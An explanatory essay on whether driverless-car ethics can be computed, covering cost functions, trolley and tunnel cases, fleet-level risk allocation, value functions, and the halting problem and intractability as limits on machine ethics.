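# Whether engineers can compute ethics: driverless cars, ethics education and the authority to decide

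## How a driverless car comes to face moral choices

In a driverless car, software steers, accelerates and brakes with nobody at the controls. Such cars already drive on public roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a post by the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, reports well over 100 million miles without a human driver. The ethical debate about these cars starts from the fact that on a shared road, a manoeuvre that makes one person safer can put another at greater risk. The car's program has to settle what the car does in such a conflict, yet many people hold that no program can compute the morally right answer. Some conclude that the engineers who write the program need an education in ethics, and others that the choice should not be theirs at all. Both views depend a good deal on how the software works.

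### From sensor readings to a path

The *driving program* is the software that uses sensor data to control steering, braking and speed. Waymo (2024) says its program perceives the surroundings, predicts how other road users will behave, and plans a journey in real time.

A driverless car's software uses readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to work out which objects are nearby, where they are and how fast they are moving, though never with certainty. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, gives the example of software that must decide whether to change lanes when it estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the car's blind spot is empty.

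Nobody knows what other road users will do, so a program can work with several possible futures at once. The planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) draws a set of possible paths for the surrounding road users, assigns each future a probability, and takes all of them into account when planning. A program of this kind also generates candidate paths for the car itself, such as braking in its lane, holding its speed or moving thirty centimetres to the left.

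To choose among the candidates the program uses a *cost function*, a formula that gives each path a score, and it takes the path with the lowest score. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which deals with hazards hidden from the car's view, the score has two parts:

J = (the sum of c(s, a) over the planning horizon) + c_f(final state)

Here s is the state of the road at a given moment, a is what the car does at that moment, and c is the cost of that action in safety, efficiency and comfort. The planning horizon is the stretch of time ahead that the program plans for, and c_f is an added cost that depends on the state at the end of it. The planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* weights these same three factors, so that in the simplest case c is (weight 1 × danger) + (weight 2 × delay) + (weight 3 × discomfort). If an engineer raises only the weight on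 delay, the car will take tighter gaps to save time.

The car then moves a little, new readings come in, and the program repeats the cycle. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, emphasizes that a driverless car makes a long sequence of choices under uncertainty, each based on probabilities about what will happen next.

Goodall reproduces a numerical example from a Google patent that shows what the danger term might contain. A car has stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would improve the view but bring some small risks. In the patent, the penalty for each bad event is the magnitude assigned to it multiplied by its probability.

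| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle coming up in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses the information it has now | 10 | 10% | 1 |
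| Another sensor loses the information it has now | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

Goodall notes that these magnitudes are only illustrations, and perhaps no car has ever used them, but they show what a cost function involves. Engineers can estimate the probabilities, at least roughly, from crash records and test drives. Somebody still has to choose to count hitting a pedestrian five times as much as colliding with an oncoming vehicle, because no crash record contains that ratio. The table also puts lives and convenience on one scale. The four kinds of crash together come to 6.5, while the spoiled right turn comes to 50 because it is certain.

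The newest commercial systems fit this picture less well. Waymo says that a learned model in its cars predicts what others will do and generates paths for the car, and that a separate layer of onboard software then checks those paths. The company trains the model partly in simulation, with rewards and penalties. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo, Tesla and the British firm Wayve now all train their networks "end to end", using errors in the final driving output to adjust every part of the network. Tesla gave up its older, hand-engineered modules, and its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained that "codifying human values was really difficult". Such a network may have no line of code or single number that sets how much weight the system gives to avoiding a pedestrian. But engineers still choose the rewards, penalties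 and examples, which influence the car's decisions through training, much as an explicit cost function does during driving.

### A truck on one side, a cyclist on the other

Suppose a car is driving in the right-hand lane, with a truck in the lane to its left and a cyclist just to its right. Edging left gives the cyclist more room but puts the car's occupant at greater risk from the truck, and edging right does the opposite. Staying in the middle of the lane also divides the risk between the cyclist and the occupant, so it doesn't avoid the trade-off.

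The scene comes from Edmond Awad, then a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, whom Foster, in *Sure, Self-Driving Cars Are Smart. But Can They Learn Ethics?*, interviewed about the industry. On any one pass almost certainly nothing happens, and a human driver would hardly notice having made a choice. Awad's point is about repetition. A manufacturer copies the same program into millions of cars, and if the scene comes up 100,000 times and some of the passes end in accidents, a small shift sideways could mean several more dead cyclists, or several fewer. (Later sections put figures on the risks.)

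Google's engineers had already worked on a practical version of the problem. Their patent, *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013), describes a method that sets a sideways distance for the car to keep from each nearby object and gives each distance a weight. Trucks get extra room because they tend to wobble, and cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians get it because a collision would have worse consequences for them. When the gap is too narrow to keep both distances, the program can keep one and break the other, or steer down the middle and break both. It may treat the distance from a pedestrian as a hard constraint, which it must never violate, and the distance from a guard rail or a small car as a soft one, which it may. In the scene with the truck and the cyclist, both reasons for leaving extra room apply at once but in opposite directions, so the car's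 position depends on the weights.

The patent shows engineers allocating risk among strangers as a routine part of design, though it is not evidence of how any car on the road behaves. In one of its examples, a driverless car with a truck on one side and a small car on the other moves towards the small car. Goodall objects that over millions of miles such a rule would shift a few crashes from truck drivers to people in small cars, none of whom agreed to it. The rule might well reduce the total harm, but it still seems unfair, and the calculation leaves out that unfairness unless somebody adds a term for it.

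### The trolley and the tunnel

Most public discussion has started from more violent examples. Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, complain that the subject has been dominated by the question of how to program cars for accidents and whether "trolley cases" can help. The *trolley problem* is a family of thought experiments about whether one may kill one person to save several. Philippa Foot published the original case in 1967, but the best-known version is Judith Jarvis Thomson's modification of it (Lawlor 2022, *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*). In Thomson's version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think the bystander may throw the switch, but that it would be wrong to push a large man off a bridge into the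 trolley's path, although that too would kill one and save five. Philosophers vary the details to find out what makes the difference. For instance, if people object less when the bystander pulls a lever that drops the man through a trapdoor, then bodily contact may be part of what troubled them.

The philosopher Jason Millar devised a version for driverless cars, called the tunnel problem. As Roger Crisp retells it on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, a car carrying one person is approaching a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child wanders into the road and blocks the entrance. The car can carry on and kill the child, or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its occupant. There may be no time for the occupant to take over, so the program must already contain a response. In this version, one of the two possible victims is inside the car and may have bought it. Millar believes that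 the case has no right answer, and proposes that owners choose the setting, within limits. Crisp suspects that there is a right answer but that we do not know it.

The tunnel is a *dilemma case*, a situation in which every available path seriously harms someone. The example of the truck and the cyclist is not, because nearly every pass ends safely for everyone. In both, though, the program trades one person's safety against another's, and the argument below depends only on that trade-off.

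### The argument in six steps

The argument appears in pieces, in different writers and in different words. Put together, it runs:

1. A car's program fixes in advance what the car does when people's interests conflict.
2. A program can only carry out a computable procedure.
3. No computable procedure gives the morally right answer in all such conflicts.
4. So whoever writes the program settles a moral question that computation does not settle.
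5. Engineers write the program.
6. So engineers need ethics education.

The opening claim, that the program fixes the car's conduct in advance, has much to support it. A driver who swerves around a jaywalker acts on instinct. In a driverless car, as Goodall puts it, software replaces the instinct, and a programmer may have written that software years before the crash. The program also fixes routine conduct, such as how closely the car follows the vehicle ahead or how much room it leaves a pedestrian. The claim is less exact for a learned system, because engineers fix the training but cannot foresee all its results. Still, the company decides when to release a new version, and the car in the tunnel runs the version already installed.

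A *computable procedure*, in the second step, is a finite list of unambiguous instructions that a machine can follow. Neural networks qualify, as do hand-written rules. Running a network is a very long series of multiplications and additions, so it is a computation, like adding up the penalties in the table. According to Teslarati, Elluswamy has written that driverless cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems" and that they learn values that match people's own by training on human driving. If so, they learn a computable procedure that gives good answers, which would be an objection to the third step but not the second.

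Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because people who call ethics "incomputable" may mean quite different things by it. There are at least four:

- A yes-or-no problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input.
- A problem is *intractable* if an algorithm could solve it in principle, but would need time or memory that grows too fast to be practical.
- A subject is *uncodifiable* if no finite set of rules captures it in a form that one could apply without further judgement.
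- A question *lacks an agreed standard* if people have not settled what would make an answer to it right, so that a programmer has no target to aim at.

It is easy to confuse whether a moral standard exists, whether it is hard to apply, and whether it can be written down. The founder of a company that makes software for driverless cars told Foster that trolley problems have no right answer, that humans struggle to find the answers, and "why would we expect that we could encode them?" The founder first denies that there is a standard, then seems to assume that there is one but that it is hard to apply, and finally questions whether it can be written down.

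These senses call for different remedies. Roff reports that one leading mathematical model for planning under uncertainty, the partially observed Markov decision process, becomes intractable for some complex problems. Engineers then use approximations, which are not guaranteed to give the best result as measured by a cost function that somebody has already chosen. If intractability were the only problem, engineers would need better algorithms, and lessons in moral philosophy would do little to help them. But Roff also makes a more basic objection, that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help", and a faster computer would not resolve it.

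People trained in philosophy also disagree about the answer. Stefan Heck, who has a doctorate in philosophy and runs a company that sells data on driving behaviour to makers of driverless cars, told Foster that a car should not kill its occupant to save someone outside. Crisp sketches an argument for the opposite view. Few people would say that a driver who dies to save the child does wrong, but many would say that a driver who hits the child does, so it is morally safer, other things equal, to program the car to sacrifice its user.

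The third step is also weaker than it may look, because it rules out only a computable procedure that is right in *all* conflicts, not one that is right in most. Hardly anyone doubts that a car should be programmed to hit a rubbish bin rather than a child. The fourth step therefore follows only for the remaining conflicts, and how much moral choice the programmer has depends on how many of those there are and how often they occur.

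The sixth step, that engineers need ethics education, also does not follow from the fifth, that they write the program. The argument needs two more premises: that engineers should go on making the moral choice, and that ethics education would help them make it well. Someone could accept the first five steps and reject either premise. The choice could go to the car's owner, as Millar proposes, or to the public, the manufacturer, an expert commission or a legislature, and the engineers would then build what the others had decided. Even then, they might need some grasp of ethics to notice when a weight on comfort also affects somebody's safety. But they would no longer need authority, the right to make a decision that binds others, which is separate from knowing the best answer. A cyclist who loses twenty centimetres of clearance to a setting in the cost function can reasonably ask who had the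 right to choose it, even if the engineer chose well.

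## Whether such choices really have to be programmed

Many of the people who build driverless cars accept that software controls the car but deny that anyone has to program it to choose whose safety comes first. They say a well-built car will not get into a situation that requires this choice.

### The engineers' denial

Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports an interview with David Twohig, who used to run Waymo's future-vehicle department. He said that journalists, philosophers and thinkers discuss the trolley problem a great deal, but engineers do not, because a driverless car must never end up in that situation. Its makers design it so that, unlike a human driver, it never reacts too late.

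The Google engineer Andrew Chatham had said much the same in 2016. According to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'*, he said that Google's cars had never had to pick between a baby stroller and a grandmother, and that such a choice would usually mean "you made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier". Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss how to avoid that mistake. Driving instructors teach learners to slow down when they turn into a narrow street where something might suddenly block the way. Kuipers, a computer scientist, calls such moments "upstream decision points", and thinks driving skill lies in recognising them rather than in choosing the lesser of two evils afterwards. The German Ethics Commission also took this defensive approach in 2017.

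Even in a real emergency, the car would lack information that the thought experiments supply. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that a learned vision system establishes only that an object is statistically similar to the people in its training data, not that it is a person. His team found that, in slightly noisy video, a commonly used system could fail for long stretches to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. Software that can miss a person in a high-visibility vest cannot be relied on to work out her age or profession. Koopman adds that a program that gave hospital staff extra protection might recognise only those wearing scrubs, and that other pedestrians might start wearing scrubs too.

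That leaves slamming on the brakes, which Chatham said is almost always the answer, because the software is most confident about what is directly ahead and controls the car more precisely when braking than when swerving. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* suggests giving weights to a few general rules in emergencies, such as decelerating, avoiding humans and staying in the lane, and accepting some failures. *What About Applied Fairness?* (2018), a machine-learning paper, argues that even an oracle that solved the trolley problem would probably be of no practical use to a car.

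Perhaps the best argument on the engineers' side comes from the philosopher Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*. The tunnel case requires both a collision that the car cannot avoid and enough control for the car to determine whom it harms, and Himmelreich doubts that the two go together. If the car's systems have failed, the crash may be unavoidable, but the car probably cannot steer either. If everything works and the car is moving slowly, there may be time to choose, but hitting the wall might only injure the occupant. At a speed that makes the wall deadly, there is probably too little time to do anything. Himmelreich offers this only as a worry, since it depends on engineering facts that he cannot settle. The low-speed case also remains a moral choice between a pedestrian's likely death and an occupant's likely injury.

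### Rare events in a large fleet

The safety record gives the engineers a good deal of support. Waymo (2026) reports that over more than 220 million miles its cars were involved in 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Prevention saves far more lives than any rule for dilemma cases could. But *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (Streetsblog USA, 2025) reports Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that the company talks about when its vehicles will be involved in fatal crashes, not whether. Most such crashes may involve no dilemma. Still, Twohig's "must never" is a design goal, which does not determine what the car does when its designers miss it.

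Nobody seems to have a good figure for how rare dilemma cases are. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* uses an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so even one case per 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year. At that rate, a fleet that had driven 220 million miles would have had less than a 2% chance of meeting even one. Chatham's fleet met no dilemma cases, but it had driven only millions of miles, so we would expect that result whether such cases are impossible or just very rare.

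Himmelreich, though a critic of trolley cases, rejects the argument from rarity for the further reason that the car must do something when a collision is unavoidable. If engineers leave dilemma cases out of the design, the car will still take the path with the lowest score, or follow whatever path its trained network produces, and the outcome will depend on settings the engineers chose for other purposes.

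### What braking and slowing down cost

"Always brake" is a simple and usually good rule, but it protects some people better than others. Suppose a child runs into the road and the next lane is empty. A car that only brakes may hit the child when it could have avoided the collision by also swerving, which Goodall notes is possible while braking. If a motorcyclist is close behind, hard braking moves some of the risk from the child to the motorcyclist. The Freewheeling essay describes an icy night on which the writer's father ran over a rabbit rather than brake and risk a skid that might have killed them both. If a pedestrian had been there instead, the skid might well have been worth risking. So the right response depends on what is in the road and how much risk to the people in the car is justified to avoid hitting it.

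Slowing down early also delays passengers. Suppose a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and a child steps out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 40 km/h stops just in time, after about 7.7 metres. At 50 km/h it would need about 12 metres, and it hits the child at about 29 km/h. A car that always passes parked vans at 40 km/h instead of 50 avoids this collision, but its passengers lose 18 seconds for each kilometre driven at the lower speed. If another child steps out only 4 metres ahead, even 30 km/h is slightly too fast to stop in time.

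Kuipers's advice is sound, but no useful speed rules out every such collision. Engineers who follow the advice still have to choose between people's interests, because they must decide how much to delay passengers for a given reduction in the risk to children.

### Bull bars and lane positions

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, answer the engineers by comparing driving software to a bull bar. This rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle helps protect the vehicle and its occupants but makes a collision more dangerous for a pedestrian or cyclist. Nobody who fits a bull bar picks a victim, and no single crash has to look like a trolley problem. Over enough vehicles and years, though, bull bars kill some people who would otherwise have lived and save others who would have died. A small choice in driving software, repeated over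 a fleet, can shift deaths between groups in the same way.

The car between the truck and the cyclist shows how this might work. Suppose a fleet has a million cars, and each one passes between a truck and a cyclist 50 times a year, which makes 50 million passes a year. The risks below are invented for illustration.

| Car's position | Risk to cyclist, per billion passes | Risk to occupant, per billion passes | Cyclists killed per year | Occupants killed per year | Total |
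|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm towards the cyclist | 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Middle of the gap | 200 | 80 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 20 cm towards the truck | 100 | 180 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

When cars keep to the middle of the gap, only about one pass in 3.6 million kills anyone, so an engineer watching test drives would never see a dilemma. Yet moving every car in the fleet 20 centimetres closer to the truck would save five cyclists a year and kill five more occupants. The total is the same, so the aim of minimising deaths does not determine which position to choose. Someone might give the cyclists more room because they create less danger on the road, or give the occupants more protection because they are the manufacturer's customers.

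Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that each side of the debate neglects part of the risk. Philosophers who discuss unavoidable accidents set the probability of a crash to one and compare only how bad the outcomes are. Engineers who concentrate on avoiding accidents minimise the probability and pay too little attention to severity. Risk depends on both probability and severity, and any manoeuvre in ordinary traffic redistributes it. In their survey scenarios, driving in the middle of the gap between people always minimised the chance of a collision, however many people were on either side. A program that aimed only to avoid collisions would therefore stay in the middle even with one person on its left and five on its right.

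The example also shows that the car has to tell a truck from a cyclist, which Google's lane-position patent already assumed, but not a doctor from a burglar. The poor classification that Koopman documents adds to the problem. If a vision system overlooks people in yellow vests, or wheelchair users because few appear in its training data, those people bear extra risk. Engineers have then distributed risk through their choice of data, probably without meaning to.

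An engineer could reply that all three positions may be far safer than a human driver, so everyone gains and the division is a detail. This is a good argument for putting the cars on the road, but it gives the manufacturer no reason to choose one position over another, and five deaths a year are too many to treat as a detail.

### Where the trolley problem misleads

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) argue that engineers do have to program cars for how to crash, and that leaving this out means knowingly giving up a responsibility. But this does not make the trolley problem a good model of the engineers' task, and they find three differences between the two. Their example is a heavy truck that leaves its lane and heads for a driverless car carrying five people. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man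 is walking.

Deciding how to program a car for a crash differs from the bystander's decision in the trolley problem. The bystander is alone, must act at once, and may consider little besides how many people would die. The people who decide on a car's program are a group, which might include engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and ordinary citizens. They work long before any crash and can consider whatever they think relevant.

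Nyholm and Smids also point out that the thought experiment leaves out moral and legal responsibility. People who sell or use driverless cars, and societies that allow them on the road, have to ask who should prevent such deaths and who should answer for them.

The remaining difference is that the bystander knows exactly what will happen, while the car's software has only estimates of the truck's weight and the grip of the road. The truck's driver may brake half a second before the impact, some of the passengers may not be wearing seat belts, and the old man may jump clear.

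Uncertainty changes the moral question as well as the calculation. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people would refuse to hit the pedestrian if he were certain to die, but might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five others. If so, the answer changes somewhere between 1% and 100%, and a program that handles both cases must contain a threshold, or a formula that implies one. The trolley problem doesn't help us find it. Even so, these differences support the argument's first step, because people who plan a car's conduct with colleagues and time to think are choosing it deliberately.

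### The value function

Roff calls the trolley problem a distraction from how these cars work. She bases her case on the partially observable Markov decision process, which models an agent that acts repeatedly without being able to see everything. The model consists of the possible states of the road, the available actions, the probabilities that an action will lead from one state to another, and the probabilities of different sensor readings in each state. Since the true state is hidden, the program works with a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every state, and updates it after each action and observation. A *policy* is a rule that matches an action to each belief.

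Each action in each state also brings a reward, which is simply a cost with its sign reversed. The *value function* gives the total reward to expect from following a policy π, starting from a belief b₀:

V^π(b₀) = the expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

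Suppose a car is approaching a parked van, and its program puts the probability of a pedestrian behind the van at 10%. The camera then picks up a moving shadow. If such shadows appear 60% of the time when someone is there and 10% of the time when nobody is, the probability rises to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%.

Suppose also that if someone is there, holding speed brings a 1% chance of hitting her, while slowing down removes the danger but adds a 5-point penalty for delay. If the engineers set the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at 1,000 points, the expected penalty for holding speed is 0.4 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 4, which is less than 5, so the car holds its speed. If they set it at 2,000, the expected penalty is 8, and the car slows down. The sensors, the belief and the mathematics are the same in both cases, so the difference in the car's decision comes from the number the engineers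 chose.

This is why Roff places the important moral choices in the value function, and in the methods engineers use when objectives such as comfort and saving energy conflict. It seems absurd to her to treat the car as having a duty not to kill, but she thinks it reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives. She also thinks nobody could simply program a learning system with the right response to a trolley case. The system might need hundreds or thousands of practice runs at similar cases, with someone specifying the right response in each, and it could still respond unexpectedly to a new one.

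Commercial systems have changed since Roff wrote in 2018, but choices of this kind remain. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI "Critic" that reviews the driving in simulation and on the road. The company has tuned it to catch unsafe and illegal driving, as well as jerky turns and uncomfortable braking. Waymo does not explain how it balances these against one another. Wherever smoother braking would slightly increase the risk to somebody outside the car, the tuning has to favour either the passengers' comfort or that person's safety.

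### Crossings, left turns and following distances

If the moral choices lie in such weights, they affect nearly every trip. Himmelreich therefore wants work on the ethics of driverless cars to focus more on ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning left across oncoming traffic. A human driver understands "slow down" without a definition, but engineers have to specify for a program how much to slow, how early, and whether it matters that another car is close behind. As with lane positions, even a small difference in the setting matters because it applies to the whole fleet at every crossing.

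If engineers tried to avoid the choice by training the car to copy human drivers, it might learn to yield less readily to some people than to others, without anyone having intended it. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to yield to pedestrians varied with age, race and income. Legal incentives could have a similar effect. American courts base damages partly on the income that a victim's dependants have lost, so a manufacturer that wanted to keep its liability constant would have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

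Following distance raises the same kind of question in a more ordinary form. A longer gap makes a collision with the car in front less likely, but takes up road space and can slow the traffic behind. Since every driverless car keeps some gap, its program sets a tradeoff between safety and delay, even if nobody at the company discussed it as a moral matter.

The first step of the argument holds only in a modest version, that a program fixes in advance how the car trades one person's risk against another's, and against delay and comfort. The same settings will shape what the car does in a dilemma case. Engineers have good reason to reject the stronger claim that they must specify in advance who is to die in such a case, since dilemma cases are rare and a car will seldom have the information to recognise one. The rest of the argument can proceed from the modest version, but the "morally right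 answer" in its third step must then include how to weigh small risks to different people against each other, which is much harder to state than a verdict on a trolley problem.

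## Mathematical limits on computing the right action

The third step of the argument is that no computable procedure gives the morally right answer in every conflict between people's interests. Two possible meanings of this claim are mathematical. Finding the right action might be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always succeeds, or intractable, meaning that the computation would take too long. Researchers have argued for both. The theorems they use are sound, but they imply much less about driverless cars than one might expect.

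### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten to zero eventually stops, but one that counts upwards until it finds an odd number divisible by two runs for ever. The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing's 1936 work on the limits of computing machines implies that no algorithm can do this in every case.

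Running a program and waiting can confirm that it stops, but can't establish that it will run forever, because a program still running after a week might stop in the next second or never.

A cleverer method might inspect the code instead of running it. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, give the standard proof that no method works every time. In slightly simplified form, it goes like this:

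1. Suppose there is a perfect checker. It takes the text of any program, together with any input, and always reports correctly whether the program halts on that input.
2. The text of a program can itself serve as an input, so one can ask the checker whether a program halts when it runs on its own text.
3. Use the checker to build a new program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and asks the checker whether that program halts on its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
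4. Now run Contrary on its own text. If it halts, the checker must have answered no, which was wrong. If it never halts, the checker must have answered yes, which was also wrong.
5. So the perfect checker cannot exist.

The proof holds however fast the computer is and whatever programming techniques are invented. But it rules out only a checker that is right about *every* program. Programmers can often prove that a particular program halts, for instance because its only loop runs exactly 100 times.

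### Four trolleys

Englert and colleagues discuss autonomous weapons and the hope that engineers could make them behave well by programming in the laws of war. They vary the trolley problem step by step, looking for a case in which only the limits of computation prevent a machine from acting rightly.

They begin with a trolley heading for a group of children. A bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will severely injure some workmen. They hold that neither choice is absolutely right, so a machine can hardly be at fault for not finding the right one.

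The next scenario has a right choice, but nobody can know what it is. The trolley is heading harmlessly for an abandoned track, and a notorious villain stands at the switch, ready to send it towards the workmen. The bystander can stop her only by shooting her. In fact she is about to repent, so the shot would injure her needlessly. If she has free will, nothing determines her choice in advance, so nobody can predict it.

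To avoid relying on free will, Englert and colleagues then replace it with ordinary ignorance. This time the villain does pull the lever, but the switch has rusted in place and the bystander doesn't know it. A human would shoot the villain needlessly, just as a robot would.

The last scenario removes all these obstacles. The railway is installing an automatic switch, and the engineer who wrote its software is the same villain, now apparently reformed. She delivers the unit in person, with the complete source code, and a robot guard has to decide whether to let her go. The robot must eventually release her if no sequence of signals would ever make the software direct a train onto a track where people are working. Otherwise, it must keep her in custody. One choice is clearly right, the code contains all the facts that determine which, nothing happens by chance, and the robot can take as long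 as it likes. Yet no algorithm makes the right choice for every piece of software she might deliver.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program halts on a given input. For any such program and input, the villain could write switch software that counts the signals it receives and then runs the program for that many steps. If the program halts within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise it sets the switch safely. If the program would halt after three million steps, the software is harmless until the three-millionth signal and deadly from then on. If the program never halts, the software is always harmless. A robot that could always tell safe switch software from malicious software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

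This version of the software always responds promptly, since it never runs the program for more steps than there are signals. Englert and colleagues include this detail to show that the robot's job remains impossible even when the software is guaranteed to respond quickly and so cannot loop forever.

The robot could try sequences of signals one after another. It will eventually find the fatal sequence if the software is malicious, but if the software is safe, the testing will never end and an innocent engineer will never get out. Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard would do better.

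The proof is correct, but the question the robot cannot answer is about a program. Everyone in the story is sure what would be right if the software were safe, and what would be right if it were malicious. A bank that had to pay a bonus to programmers whose code never crashes would face the same difficulty, and we would not conclude that bonuses are incomputable. Any rule, moral or not, can become undecidable if it depends on what an arbitrary program will do.

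Englert and colleagues imagine a future in which cars travel in tightly spaced convoys, and terrorists have tampered with the control software so that whole convoys crash. The army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles, inspect their autopilots, and use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. No drone could always judge this correctly, because it would have to establish what an unknown program would do on every possible input. A car does not have to solve that problem to pass a cyclist.

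The theorem matters more to whoever has to approve the car. No test can determine, for every possible driving program, whether it would swerve onto a pavement on some input. Strictly, this holds only for machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many possible states, so in principle one could check them all, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 states, far too many to check in practice.

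Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by writing programs that are easy to reason about. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring the makers of intelligent machines to supply a precise specification, the software, and a machine-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof is routine, even though no algorithm can find one for every correct program. Somebody would still have to write the specification and decide, for example, whether the car may ever mount a pavement to avoid a worse crash.

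They also worry that people will misuse the theorem. A government whose weapon had committed a war crime might call the crime a provably unavoidable exception. A carmaker could try the same excuse after a crash, but it would be a bad one, because the theorem rules out a method that catches every fault in every program and doesn't show that the fault behind the crash was impossible to catch.

### From the halting problem to "machines can't be moral"

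*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) reaches a much stronger conclusion. Its argument concerns machines that reason from moral principles they have inferred from examples of human conduct. In Passamonti's general formulation, such a machine must determine whether action x has moral property P, given that x must be consistent with all the machine's earlier moral commitments. The consistency condition comes from a psychological account in which people reason by testing a new judgement against the principles and judgements they already accept.

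Passamonti then holds that a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation, and in time. Guaranteeing this would require a "Moral Checking Machine" that could determine in advance whether the agent will reach a decision or calculate forever. Since the halting problem is undecidable, Passamonti concludes that no such guarantee is possible and that these machines are therefore not moral agents.

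The example is a military drone with three commitments: to destroy military targets, to minimise collateral damage and to respect international law. After it has decided to strike an airbase, a group of civilians, apparently human shields, gathers near the target, and the drone has to decide whether to abort. If its calculation never ends, the drone carries out its earlier decision and kills the civilians, without having decided to strike with them there.

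I do not think Passamonti's conclusion follows, though the possibility is disturbing and does not depend on the drone having bad values. The halting theorem shows that no single checker can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. It does not imply that nobody could know whether this particular drone's program will always finish, which is what Passamonti needs. If the program considers two options, scores each against three commitments and takes the better one, it plainly will finish.

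Learned systems are, if anything, an easier case. A standard neural network performs the same fixed number of multiplications and additions for every image, so engineers know in advance that it will produce an answer. Passamonti emphasises that nobody can read the moral knowledge inside such a system. This makes it hard to foresee *which* answer the system will produce, a serious problem but a separate one from whether it will produce any. If a system reasons in a loop that might not end, engineers can limit the number of rounds.

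Engineers can also set a deadline. A timer could make the drone abort if it has not reached a new decision half a second after the civilians appear. In Passamonti's story, the drone strikes only because somebody made striking the default. A driving program could likewise keep a braking path ready and follow it whenever it can't find a better path in time. Choosing the default is a moral decision, since braking hard may endanger a motorcyclist behind. But engineers can make that decision in advance, when they have time to think.

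Passamonti also assumes that a human operator in the same position would always decide something, even if only to carry on. But people freeze, and a driver who sees a child in the road and does nothing for two seconds has also failed to decide in time. If moral agency required a decision in every situation, no human would have it. Passamonti concedes that many of the drone's decisions may be computable, and claims only that nobody can be certain of this beforehand. This uncertainty is a reason to test and limit such machines, but a weak reason to deny that they ever act morally.

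### Ninety-five trillion plans

Intractability is a more practical worry because it can affect even problems that an algorithm could solve. Passamonti credits Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, with showing that moral problems are intractable because possible choices combine in so many ways.

Suppose a car can choose among five manoeuvres at each step: brake, hold its speed, accelerate, edge left or edge right. Two steps give 5 × 5 = 25 plans, and each further step multiplies the number by five. The last column assumes a computer that scores a billion plans a second.

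| Steps | Number of plans | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 3 millionths of a second |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | a hundredth of a second |
| 15 | about 31 billion | 31 seconds |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 26 hours |

A computer a thousand times faster would let the car handle only about four more steps in the same time. This kind of growth, in which each addition to the problem multiplies the work, is *exponential*. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. This is called *polynomial* growth.

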